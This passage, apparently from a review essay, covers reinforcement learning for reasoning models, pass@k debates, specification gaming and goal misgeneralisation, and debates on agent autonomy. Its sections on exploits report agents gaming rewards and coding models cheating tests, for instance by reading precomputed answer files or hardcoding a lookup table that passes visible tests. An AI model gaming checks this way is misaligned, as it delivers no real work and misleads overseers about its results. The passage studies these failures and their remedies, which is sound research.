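R1-Zero's responses were hard to read, so Guo and colleagues trained another model, DeepSeek-R1, from the same base. They began by training it on thousands of worked examples, most of which came from R1-Zero. The researchers kept R1-Zero's correct, readable responses, people rewrote some in a conversational style, and a language model rewrote the rest to match. The next stages were reinforcement learning, fine-tuning, and a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded responses people would prefer. The fine-tuning stage used about 800,000 samples, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

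| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after first examples | R1 after first reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese high-school olympiad 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 83.3% |
| Competitive programming rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 2029 |

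The final R1 was much better at following instructions and programming, but R1-Zero remained ahead on the olympiad and science questions. Strong reasoning therefore did not require human-style examples, at least on these tests. The table does not isolate the effect of these examples, because R1's later stages also added other data and rewards.

The examples also changed how the model wrote. R1-Zero usually wrote "we" or avoided pronouns, while R1, like its examples, more often wrote "I". Guo and colleagues warn that R1's vivid style of thinking mostly reflects their design choices and is not a sign of human-like intelligence.

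### When the model also writes the problems

Researchers still had to collect tens of thousands of problems with checkable answers for this kind of training. A 2025 method called Absolute Zero removes that step by having one language model both write problems and solve them. Each problem consists of a short program, an input and an output, with one of the three missing. The model has to predict the output, find an input that produces the given output, or write the program. Running the code shows whether the answer is right.

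When the model writes a problem, its reward is 1 minus its success rate at solving it, or zero if it never succeeds. A problem it solves in a quarter of its attempts gives a reward of 0.75, and one it always solves gives none. Alice, the goal-setting agent in asymmetric self-play, had a similar incentive.

This is closer to AlphaGo Zero than R1-Zero is, because no person writes the problems or solutions. But people still chose the kinds of problems, and the model had already learned to program from code and text that people wrote.

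### New to people or new to the model

A strategy can be new to people, to the model that training started from, to both or to neither. AlphaGo Zero started with random weights, so everything it learned was new to it. People already knew the small avalanche, but not the corner variation the program later favoured. Contest problems have known solutions, so R1-Zero could improve greatly without finding anything new to people. It is harder to determine whether its reasoning was new to the base model.

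Self-checking, at least, was probably not new. Guo and colleagues note that the base model's training data contained a substantial amount of worked reasoning, including some web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of self-correction from another base model that had received no reinforcement learning for reasoning. In one, the model is asked how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. It gets a negative number, rejects it as impossible, reaches a second contradiction, then tries another approach and gets the correct answer, 73.

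Yue and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes solutions that the base model can already produce more likely. Their main test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt seems almost incapable when tried once, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose there are two such problems, and training raises the chance per attempt to 60% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. The average chance of success in one attempt (pass@1) rises from 1% to 30%, but the average chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) falls from 92% to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

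In practice, researchers don't know p, so they draw n responses, check which are correct, and estimate pass@k as the share of all possible groups of k responses that contain at least one correct response. For example, if one of four responses is correct, half of the possible pairs include it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%.

Yue and colleagues tracked both measures while training a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO. These are its scores on mathematics problems that it had not trained on:

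| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The same pattern appeared across several model families in mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained model solved more problems when each model had only a few attempts, but the base model matched or overtook it when both had many. With repeated attempts at the 30 AIME problems from 2024, one trained model solved 19, while its base model solved those 19 and four others. In a sample of programming problems, however, the trained model solved one that the base model did not.

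Yue and colleagues also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on solutions written by R1, and it outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. In their comparisons, a model learned something new from examples but not from reinforcement learning, which is nearly the reverse of the result in Go. They suggest that the size of the search explains the difference. A Go player has at most 362 options per turn, including passing, while a language model chooses from a huge number of possible texts. The base model's habits make success possible in that space, but they also mean that few responses during training depart from them.

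### Objections and newer evidence

A model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, and hundreds of attempts give it many chances to do so. Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand and found at least one valid solution for most of the hardest problems that the base model solved. However, the example with the town's residents, which they present as correct, contains two arithmetic errors. The model adds four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024 and two others to get 805 instead of 905, and the errors cancel when it subtracts one total from the other. Such lucky answers inflate pass@k, but the same trend appeared on programming problems, where guessing rarely passes all the tests.

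The test can also understate what training achieves. A method that works once in 256 attempts is little use if nobody can tell which attempt is right, so making it reliable is a gain in ability even if the method is not new to the model. Other researchers have replied that reinforcement learning looks better when the reasoning is scored as well as the answer, or when training is longer and carefully controlled, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) note in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

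Cai and colleagues identify a reason ordinary training has trouble going further. If all 16 responses to a problem are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards for that problem. When each response has a 1% chance of success, all 16 are wrong 85% of the time. A robot with a sparse reward faces the same difficulty before its first success.

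Their remedy restores some guidance. In each of three rounds, they measure how many attempts the model needs for each problem and select 20 problems near the limit of its ability. They train it on a stronger model's solutions to those problems, then run reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The result shows that training can extend the limit of a model's ability, but the stronger model's solutions may account for much of the gain.

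A base model that fails a problem in all 256 attempts may still be able to solve it. A model with a success rate of one in a thousand fails 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. An increase in pass@256 could therefore mean that training made a very rare solution more common.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined which token choices change by comparing a 4-billion-parameter base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning on 120 AIME problems. Training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then let the base model write the responses, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This replaced about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement.

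Some effective changes were surprisingly small. The trained model almost always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with that word alone recovered 35% of the improvement. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places cut accuracy to 4.5%. The trained model wrote "wait" about 19 times as often as the base model, but the word apparently helps only in the right places. Most of the substitutions in successful responses to the hardest problems were ordinary words, not signs of reflection.

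With 256 attempts, the base model and the trained model each solved about 61% of the problems, as Yue and colleagues' argument would predict. The combination solved 67.5%, a statistically significant lead over the trained model but not quite a significant one over the base model. Reinforcement learning had apparently taught the trained model useful choices while making its responses too similar. In 16 responses to a problem, it produced about 3 different openings, compared with nearly 16 for the base model. The result shows that a trained model's own pass@k can underestimate what it learned, though Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the combination found reasoning the base model could never produce.

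## Strategies that satisfy the objective but not the designer

Most reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well. DeepSeek's training, for example, rewarded correct answers without checking the reasoning. A search that can find an ingenious solution can therefore also find a way to score without doing the task. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected about 60 examples by then. Researchers often call it reward hacking when the exploit targets the reward or its measurement.

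### A boat that never finishes

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The researchers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly, but they rewarded the agent with the game's score, which the game awards for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

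In a hypothetical boat race, finishing takes 100 seconds and passes 50 targets worth 10 points each, for a total of 500. If the boat can instead circle in a lagoon, hitting three targets every 5 seconds, it earns 600 in the same time. An algorithm that compares only these totals has no information that people prefer finishing. A bonus of more than 100 points for finishing would make it the higher-scoring strategy, but only if every game stopped after 100 seconds. A boat that can circle for 200 seconds earns 1,200, so the bonus would have to exceed 700, and the designer would have to know about the lagoon to set it correctly.

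A weaker algorithm might never have found the lagoon. Krakovna and colleagues point out that better algorithms can find more intricate exploits, so mistakes in a specification matter more as algorithms improve.

### Bricks, hands and falling creatures

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues tried to train a simulated arm to stack one Lego brick on another. Random exploration was very unlikely to achieve this, so they added partial rewards. At each step, the agent could earn 0.125 for having its fingers at the brick, 0.25 for holding it at least 3 cm above the table, or 1 for having stacked it. While they were designing these rewards, one agent earned the grasping reward by flipping the brick over, because the program measured the brick's height from the wrong point. According to Krakovna and colleagues, that point was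 the bottom face, which rises when the brick turns over.

Another agent got stuck holding the brick instead of stacking it, because stacking meant losing the grasping reward before receiving the stacking reward. Holding was not the best policy under the published reward values. It would earn at most 37.5 over a whole episode of 150 steps, while policies that stacked reliably earned more than 100.

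Agents can also exploit human judgement. In a 2017 experiment that Krakovna and colleagues describe, a simulated hand was trained to grasp an object, with people's evaluations supplying the reward. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on the screen.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects similar cases from evolutionary search. In this method, which is different from reinforcement learning, a program keeps a population of candidate designs and repeatedly copies the better ones with random changes.

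| What the researchers wanted | What the search favoured | What it produced |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated creatures that walk | Average speed over the ground for ten seconds | Tall, rigid bodies that fell over |
| A repaired sorting program | Output with no numbers out of order | A program that always returned an empty list |
| A smooth aircraft landing | Low recorded force on the aircraft and pilot | A force so large that the simulator's number overflowed to zero |
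| Many ways for an arm with a disabled gripper to move a box | Variety in the box's final positions | An arm that hit the box so that it forced the gripper open, then held it |

These are 32 anecdotes chosen from 90 submissions, so they show that such results happen but not how often.

### Three sources of surprise

The arm with the disabled gripper did move the box to many places, though by a method its designers had tried to rule out, whereas the falling creatures never walked. Surprising behaviour can come from at least three sources, which call for different responses.

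- A valid solution that nobody foresaw scores well and achieves what the designer wanted. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which surprised Go experts when AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol.
- A flaw in the reward, success test or simulator lets the agent score well without achieving what the designer wanted. The boat is an example, and so are the hiders that pushed ramps through the arena wall in hide-and-seek.
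- A learned goal that differs from the intended one produces the right behaviour in training. In new situations the agent still acts competently, but towards something else, and it scores badly even on a correct reward.

Whether a strategy is a valid solution or an exploit depends on what the designer wanted. Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 and the flipped brick at opposite ends of a spectrum and say they have no objective way to divide it. The flick puts the block in the correct bin, so it is valid by the benchmark's test. If the block stood for a glass, the same movement would be an exploit, even though the training would be the same.

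### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed how an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. They used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward, 10 points, for reaching a coin. They trained the agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

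Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward on every training level, so the agent could not learn the difference from the reward. To see more precisely what it had learned, the researchers let it pass through the wall at the end of the level. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time, although the critic gave its highest scores to positions just before the wall. The actor and the critic had apparently learned different substitutes for the coin.

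Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin on 59.13% of them. A simple program that chose at random among three rightward moves got it on 55.50%, so most of the agent's successes were probably accidents in which the coin happened to be on its path. Without this comparison, 59% might have looked like evidence that the agent was aiming for the coin.

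Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem in Langosco and colleagues' experiment. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that in another replication, spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Some other tasks need more variety. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues tested three maze games, including one in which a mouse must find cheese that is usually in a corner. In two of the games, the agent kept pursuing the wrong goal until the right one required different behavior in about 10% of training levels, while 1% was enough in the third.

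An agent loses little reward by ignoring rare levels where the wrong goal and the intended one differ. Suppose the highest possible total reward on any level is 1, and the goals differ on a proportion α of levels. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most α on average. If α is 1%, its average score is already within 0.01 of the best possible, and training may stop before it learns the difference.

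Liu and colleagues' agent reached many other goals when tested, even though it was trained on a single goal and could have satisfied that objective while ignoring the goal input.

### Exploits in recent language models

Researchers have measured exploits more systematically in language models that write and run code. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that they could complete honestly or by taking shortcuts, such as using a file of precomputed answers near the input data. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

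All 13 models exploited the shortcuts more often on harder versions of the tasks with the same shortcuts available. R1-Zero's rate rose to 22.3%, and the two Claude models' rates rose to 1.8% and 1.2%. The Claude increases are too small to be reliable individually, but the pattern across models is clear. A shortcut becomes relatively more attractive when the intended solution takes more work.

Those models date from 2024 and 2025. Gui (2026) tested newer coding models in *Coding or Cheating?* and found that nearly all of them tried to recover the answer instead of deriving it, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui attributes this to a shortcut learned in training environments that leaked answers.

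In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build 30 programs, ranging from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests combined the same features. Their programs passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed many of the hidden ones. One supposed compiler was a 2,900-line lookup table of answers to the visible tests.

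The researchers call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap. Among the worst tenth of runs, this gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the program. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated the gap entirely. The measure does not separate exploits from ordinary mistakes. A program written in good faith would also have a gap if its features worked separately but not together.

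### Whether guidance reduces exploits

Dense rewards give an agent more to exploit. If each of five reward terms had an independent 10% chance of containing a serious mistake, there would be a 41% chance that at least one did. All three unexpected failures that Popov and colleagues describe came from the partial rewards, as did the circling bicycle described earlier. An agent rewarded only for a finished stack gets no reward for flipping the brick, unless the test for a finished stack is itself wrong.

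Rewarding only the final goal removes those opportunities but doesn't constrain how the agent reaches it. The empty list passed a test of the final result that gave no partial credit for intermediate steps. The agent can also still exploit simulator errors, and it may be more likely to find them when it has no recommended route. The outcome then depends on which kind of success the agent finds first. If it can trigger a faulty success test after 1,000 attempts but needs 10,000 to do the task properly, training will reinforce exploiting the fault long before the agent finds a real solution.

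Agents trained without a designed reward can still have an incentive to do something other than what the designer intended. Single-goal agents detoured to states that resembled the goal when researchers prevented that resemblance from being lost.

Popov and colleagues provide the closest comparison for robots. In their stacking task, an agent with only the success reward learned nothing from ordinary starting positions. When episodes began at points along a successful controller's path, the agent learned the task from the same reward with every random seed. The task could therefore be learned without partial rewards, but only with another form of guidance. Popov and colleagues mention no exploits in those runs, but they did not count exploits under any of their rewards. Liu and colleagues did not count them either when comparing guided and unguided agents.

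The language models DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share the same architecture and initial training on text, but V3 then learned mainly from examples, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. In Thaman's tests, V3 exploited a shortcut in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%, with similar differences in all four families of tasks. Human examples may have taught V3 to follow the expected procedure, or reinforcement learning may have taught R1-Zero to look for anything that passes a check. Thaman calls the comparison observational because the models' later training differed in more than one way.

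EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that exploits were harder to elicit than expected with reinforcement learning on about 750 coding problems. The researchers suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to carry an exploit over from one problem to another.

Partial rewards can create exploits, while examples may discourage them, so the effect of guidance seems to depend on its type. Counting exploits in guided and unguided robots with equal success rates would test this, but none of the robot studies described here did so.

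### Remedies and their costs

Designers usually repair the reward or simulator after finding an exploit, which can take many rounds. Lehman and colleagues describe a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms in which the algorithm placed all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected their model, the search found an arrangement that violated another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

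Blocking common shortcuts in advance can work well. Thaman restricted the models' access to files, checked intermediate steps and protected the grading program. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed (83.2% and 82.8%). Thaman expects smaller gains from these measures if models get better at finding subtle exploits.

Another option is to use human examples or judgement. OpenAI suggested demonstrations for the boat, since nearly all people would try to finish the race. But demonstrations could discourage useful unexpected strategies, such as the flick, as well as useless ones, such as the boat's circling. Human evaluations are less restrictive, but people can reward behavior that only looks successful, as they did with the hovering hand.

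The main remedy for goal misgeneralisation is more varied training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues automated the choice of levels by favouring those where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score. If the mouse ignores the cheese and goes to the corner, it gets more levels with the cheese elsewhere. In that game, the method worked when only 1% of the original levels distinguished the two goals, while random selection needed about 10%. The method needs a source of levels that distinguish the goals and a good estimate of the best possible score. In a game with keys and chests, one version with poor estimates did worse than random selection.

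Armstrong and colleagues instead used a program to generate two hypotheses about the reward from unlabelled images of the new levels. A person chose one, and the agent trained on it. The agent got the coin on 71.70% of the test levels, compared with 59.13% for the ordinary agent. A version that pursued both hypotheses, without the person's choice, reached 65.42%, so the choice accounts for only part of the improvement. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes the results hard for others to check.

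## Greater autonomy or an unusual objective

People can interpret an unexpected strategy such as the flick in two ways. On the autonomy reading, the agent was able to work out its own solution because nobody had told it how to solve the task. On the objective reading, the agent did what its training favoured, and the result looks inventive only because the objective was unusual or observers had not foreseen its consequences.

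Several researchers have stated versions of the autonomy reading. The objective reading is mostly an inference from findings by researchers who do not draw that conclusion.

### The case for autonomy

In their 2024 preprint, Liu and colleagues write that the different ways of moving the block point towards "broader research questions about autonomous capabilities". They suggest that the lack of guidance "perhaps" caused the creative-looking behaviour. Nimonkar and colleagues state more firmly that dense rewards "pigeonhole" agents into known solutions, while an agent with only a goal is free to try strategies that its designer never envisioned.

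Silver, the first author of the AlphaGo Zero paper, and Sutton make the broadest version of this argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that an agent that only imitates people can reproduce many human abilities but probably cannot exceed them in many important fields. An agent that had learned to reason from human writing 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events in terms of spirits, and one from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's laws. People needed experiments to move beyond each way of thinking, so they think an agent also has to act in the world and learn from the results.

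Silver and Sutton argue that human judgement can also limit what an agent discovers. If an expert scores cake recipes before anyone bakes them, the agent cannot discover a recipe that the expert undervalues, but it can if people eat the cake and report how it tasted. They call this tasting feedback a grounded reward because it measures a consequence of the action. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, trains agents by reinforcement learning with no human data, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*.

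Silver and Sutton argue for letting agents find their own methods, but people still choose the agents' goals. In their design, a user asks for something broad, such as better fitness, and a neural network turns the request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The reward is later corrected based on how satisfied the user is. They also quote DeepSeek's statement that a model given the right incentives "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies", though people provide those incentives.

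### The case for an unusual objective

The strongest support for the view that an unusual objective produces these strategies is the implicit reward that Bastankhah and colleagues found in single-goal training. This reward draws the agent towards states that resemble the goal, which can explain its exploration without assuming that the agent is creative. They present this explanation as a way to understand and control complicated behaviour, and do not say that it rules out autonomy.

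People chose the goal and the simulator, which together determine what methods can work. How surprising a result is also depends on how well the observer had predicted it.

The two readings are easiest to compare if "autonomy" has one meaning, but researchers use at least three.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as lacking autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own perceptions and learning. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes this definition and notes that many authors rely on it. By this standard, an agent trained on a single goal is more autonomous than one trained with a dense reward, because the designer supplies less knowledge. That would be true even if the agent lifted the block as expected in every run, so the flick is not evidence for or against greater autonomy.

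*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) instead bases its test of autonomy on where decisions are made. Outside input is acceptable as long as the agents remain the main decision-makers. Trading programs that rigidly follow their firms' strategies fail this test, even in a busy market. The block-moving policy does better, since nobody programmed either of its methods. The paper also expresses the belief that agents with more autonomy are better able to develop novel strategies. Even if that is true, a novel strategy does not prove autonomy, because random changes and selection can also produce one, as they did with the simulated creatures that fell over instead of walking.

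The most demanding definition requires an agent to generate its own goals as well as pursue them. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, call such agents "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "end". An agent given its goals from outside does not qualify, even if it reaches them in inventive ways.

### Choosing means and choosing ends

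Much of the disagreement disappears if we distinguish an agent's choice of goal from its choice of how to reach that goal when nobody has specified a method. The flick is evidence only about the choice of method.

An agent may also have only partial control over its goals, picking the goal for each attempt while people set the criteria for choosing it.

| System | Chooses the method | Chooses the goal of each attempt | Decides what counts as a good goal |
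|---|---|---|---|
| Single-goal training | The agent | People | People |
| Asymmetric self-play | Bob | Alice | People, through Alice's reward |
| Absolute Zero | The model, as solver | The same model, as problem writer | People, through the reward for writing problems |

Colas and colleagues list four things that an autotelic agent might learn: how to represent goals, which goals are valid, which goal to pursue next, and how to measure progress towards it. Only the choice of the next goal is essential, and people can supply the rest. In single-goal training, the agent learns its own representation of the goal and, in effect, its own measure of progress, which many autotelic agents get from their designers. But it never chooses which goal to pursue in the simulator, so it is not autotelic.

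Asymmetric self-play is harder to classify because the answer depends on what counts as the agent. Alice and Bob together are autotelic, since the pair generates the goals that it learns to reach, but Bob alone is not, because his goals come from Alice. Colas and colleagues accept this kind of reclassification when they discuss Agent57, a game-playing program in which a separate mechanism decides how much weight to give to exploration. Its designers did not describe this as setting goals, but Colas and colleagues argue that the program can be called autotelic, without any change to its code, if the mechanism counts as part of the agent.

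Absolute Zero needs no such regrouping, since a single model writes and solves the problems. Its freedom is still narrow, because its choice of problems depends on a reward that people wrote. Alice's choices depend on a reward in the same way. If the researchers had rewarded Alice for building tall towers, it would probably have built them.

Human influence remains even when the explicit standard is removed. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, let a language model with 4 billion parameters propose its own tasks, write and run code, and save notes for later runs. Left alone, it chose to build a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several programs for recognising square numbers. The researchers point out that such exercises are common in the model's training text. The model explored its files only when the prompt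 encouraged it to, and it sometimes repeated a task because it had not recorded finishing it.

Nachkov and colleagues conclude that no system is absolutely open-ended, because its design, objectives and environment always constrain it. Their own agent had explicit instructions to invent tasks. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which researchers watch whether an agent called Eko sets tasks, experiments or plays without being prompted.

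*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) describes building agents that represent, generate and select their own goals as a major open challenge. It also notes that the environment shapes goals indirectly, by limiting what an agent can experience. Human goals are shaped in the same way, so if choosing goals required freedom from all outside influence, people could not choose theirs either.

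### Measuring how far a system pursues a goal

An agent can pursue a goal single-mindedly whether or not it chose that goal. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a way to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal. They represent the goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a value. A system is goal-directed towards that function to the extent that assuming it optimises the function predicts its behaviour. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that attributing goals to a system is justified when it helps to predict what the system does.

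In their example, a mouse starts between two squares, one of which contains cheese. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. The measure compares the mouse with an imaginary one whose probability of making each move is proportional to

exp(β × utility)

where β describes how reliably the imaginary mouse pursues the cheese. The value that fits best is β = ln 2, which gives the two moves weights of 2 and ½ and so predicts the right move 80% of the time. The average logarithm of the predicted probabilities is then

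0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

while a coin toss would score ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69 and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure captures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident, not whether it succeeds.

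MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one edge. When they enlarged the target area, the best policy's score for the official goal fell, because a larger target is easier to reach and reaching it is weaker evidence that a policy aims for it. When they had the program search for the utility function that best predicted the policy, the score stayed high. The policy always headed for the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal than the official one described it better.

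The flicking policy could give a similar result. The goal "get the block against the wall, then across it" might predict its movements better than "get the block into the other bin". The measure would then assign the policy a goal that nobody gave it. But the narrower goal would compactly describe a method, and a high score would not show that the agent had chosen a goal for itself.

The result also depends on which variables the researcher examines. A policy that reliably flicks the block and one that reliably lifts it would both look strongly goal-directed if scored on the block's final position, but the lifting policy would probably score higher on whether the fingers hold the block. Any policy that never acts randomly is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so a score based on those actions is uninformative. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as the evidence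 that a particular set of variables provides, and a low score does not prove that a system has no goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible. The mouse's goal could be this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to hunger, and its behaviour in one grid may fit all three. They conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. The two papers disagree less than the title suggests, since MacDermott and colleagues already concede that the choice of variables matters. The same problem arises with the robot arm. "Block in the bin" and "block in the bin, undamaged" are different goals, but no one can tell them apart in a simulator where blocks never break.

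Rajcic and Søgaard's other objection is that the measure treats everything outside the agent as a fixed environment, but two mice racing for the same cheese each respond to what the other will do. Methods that account for this quickly require too much computation as the number of possible decisions grows. Scoring agents trained through self-play, such as the hiders and seekers or Alice and Bob, would run into this problem.

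### Where the agent begins and ends

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) take the dependence on description further. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and they adapt four conditions for it from earlier philosophical work: the system must have a boundary separating it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions in pursuit of that goal. They argue that checking any of these conditions first requires a choice that the system does not determine. They call the full set of these choices a reference frame.

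Their main example is a thermostat. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the description "its goal is 20 degrees". An observer needs another principle to explain why that goal is meaningless but a working thermostat's goal is not.

Applied to the robot arm, each condition leaves room for disagreement:

- The boundary may or may not include the random number generator. If it does, the difference between a flicking run and a lifting run came from inside the agent. If it does not, something outside the agent decided which method it learned.
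- The source of the flick is the policy if the causal model covers only the policy, the arm and the block. A model that also includes the researchers' choice of goal and the simulator's friction traces part of the flick back to them.
- The goal could be the observation that people supplied or the states that currently resemble it, and before the first success these can lead in different directions.
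- The finished policy is a fixed rule that always gives the same action probabilities in the same state, so one observer may call it unadaptive. Another may count any change of action in response to a change of state, or may include the training process, in which case it adapts a great deal.

Two people could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the agent acted autonomously. Once they agree on a frame, they can still ask whether less guidance leads to more methods, or whether a change inside the network changes where the agent goes, and expect the same answer. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, though they mention usefulness for prediction and explanation as one possible criterion. They have not yet formally proved their argument.

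Their discussion of goals also shows a weakness in explaining behaviour by an unusual objective. Any behaviour is optimal under some reward function. If the reward is always zero, for example, every policy is optimal, including a random one. Finding a reward that an agent's behaviour maximises therefore explains very little by itself. The implicit reward is more convincing because Bastankhah and colleagues derived it from the training method and then changed it to see whether the agent's behaviour changed too.

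### What the differences between runs prove

The runs that learned to flick had the same official objective as those that learned to lift, so that objective alone cannot determine the method. This counts against a simple version of the view that the objective explains the strategy, in which anyone who knew the goal could deduce the behaviour.

Differences between runs do not show that the agents were autonomous, because small early differences between seeds can grow as each run learns from its own experience. Unusual objectives can also explain the result. Runs that share an official objective start with different representations and so have different implicit rewards.

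The single policy that flicks blocks near the wall and lifts the others is better evidence of choosing a method to suit the goal. Raising the wall without retraining the policy would test this further. If the policy switched to lifting when a flick could no longer clear the wall, it would be selecting a method by its likely result, but if it kept flicking blocks into the wall, it would have learned two habits, each triggered by its own cue.

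A behavior can have a causal explanation and still be autonomous. People call many human choices free, even though those choices have causes such as upbringing, habit and hunger. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) defends a view of this kind, in which what is up to an agent is always subject to a changing set of influences. The paper contrasts this with the philosopher Helen Steward's view that agency is incompatible with a fully determined world and that most animals, perhaps all, have agency.

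Neither view helps decide between the readings. If Steward is right, a program whose every step follows from its code and seed has no agency, with or without guidance. If influences are compatible with autonomy, the implicit reward is one more influence, and both guided and unguided agents could have some autonomy. Experiments can settle the narrower question of whether removing guidance changes what agents do in the way the autonomy reading predicts.

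### Experiments that could separate the readings

One key question is whether the absence of guidance produces variety or whether only the content of the guidance matters. The test described earlier, which counts the methods used by guided and unguided agents with equal success rates, would address this, but Liu and colleagues have not run it.

The effective number of methods, defined as the exponential of the entropy of their shares, is a better measure than a plain count because it reflects how often each method appears. In twenty runs, ten flicks and ten lifts give 2.0, while one flick and nineteen lifts give about 1.2. A plain count would be two in both cases.

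The experiment would need at least three groups: no guidance, a reward for lifting, and a reward that is roughly neutral between the methods, such as one for moving the block horizontally towards the other bin. Both readings predict less variety when the reward favours lifting, so that comparison cannot separate them. The neutral reward can. If guidance as such suppresses invention, this group should also show less variety than the unguided one. If agents simply follow their objectives, it should show about as much. (Even this reward might slightly favour pushing, so researchers would want to try several.)

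Another key question is how much of the surprise comes from what the observer doesn't know. Before training, people could divide 100 points among the methods they think an agent might use. One group would see only a description of the task, a second would also get the objective and time to experiment with the simulator, and a third would get maps of goal similarity from early in training. If the extra information made the flick easy to predict, the first group's surprise would mostly reflect their lack of information.

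The hide-and-seek researchers came closest to this. They predicted that agents would build forts but did not predict box surfing. Their forecast was informal, however, and they had built the game themselves.

Forecasts could weaken the autonomy reading's appeal to surprise, but they could not settle the matter alone. People can often predict what a friend will choose in a restaurant, while weather is hard to predict even though it involves no choice. Colas and colleagues add that observers' judgement will probably always play a part in evaluating agents that set their own goals, because researchers hope these agents will behave in ways that people find interesting.

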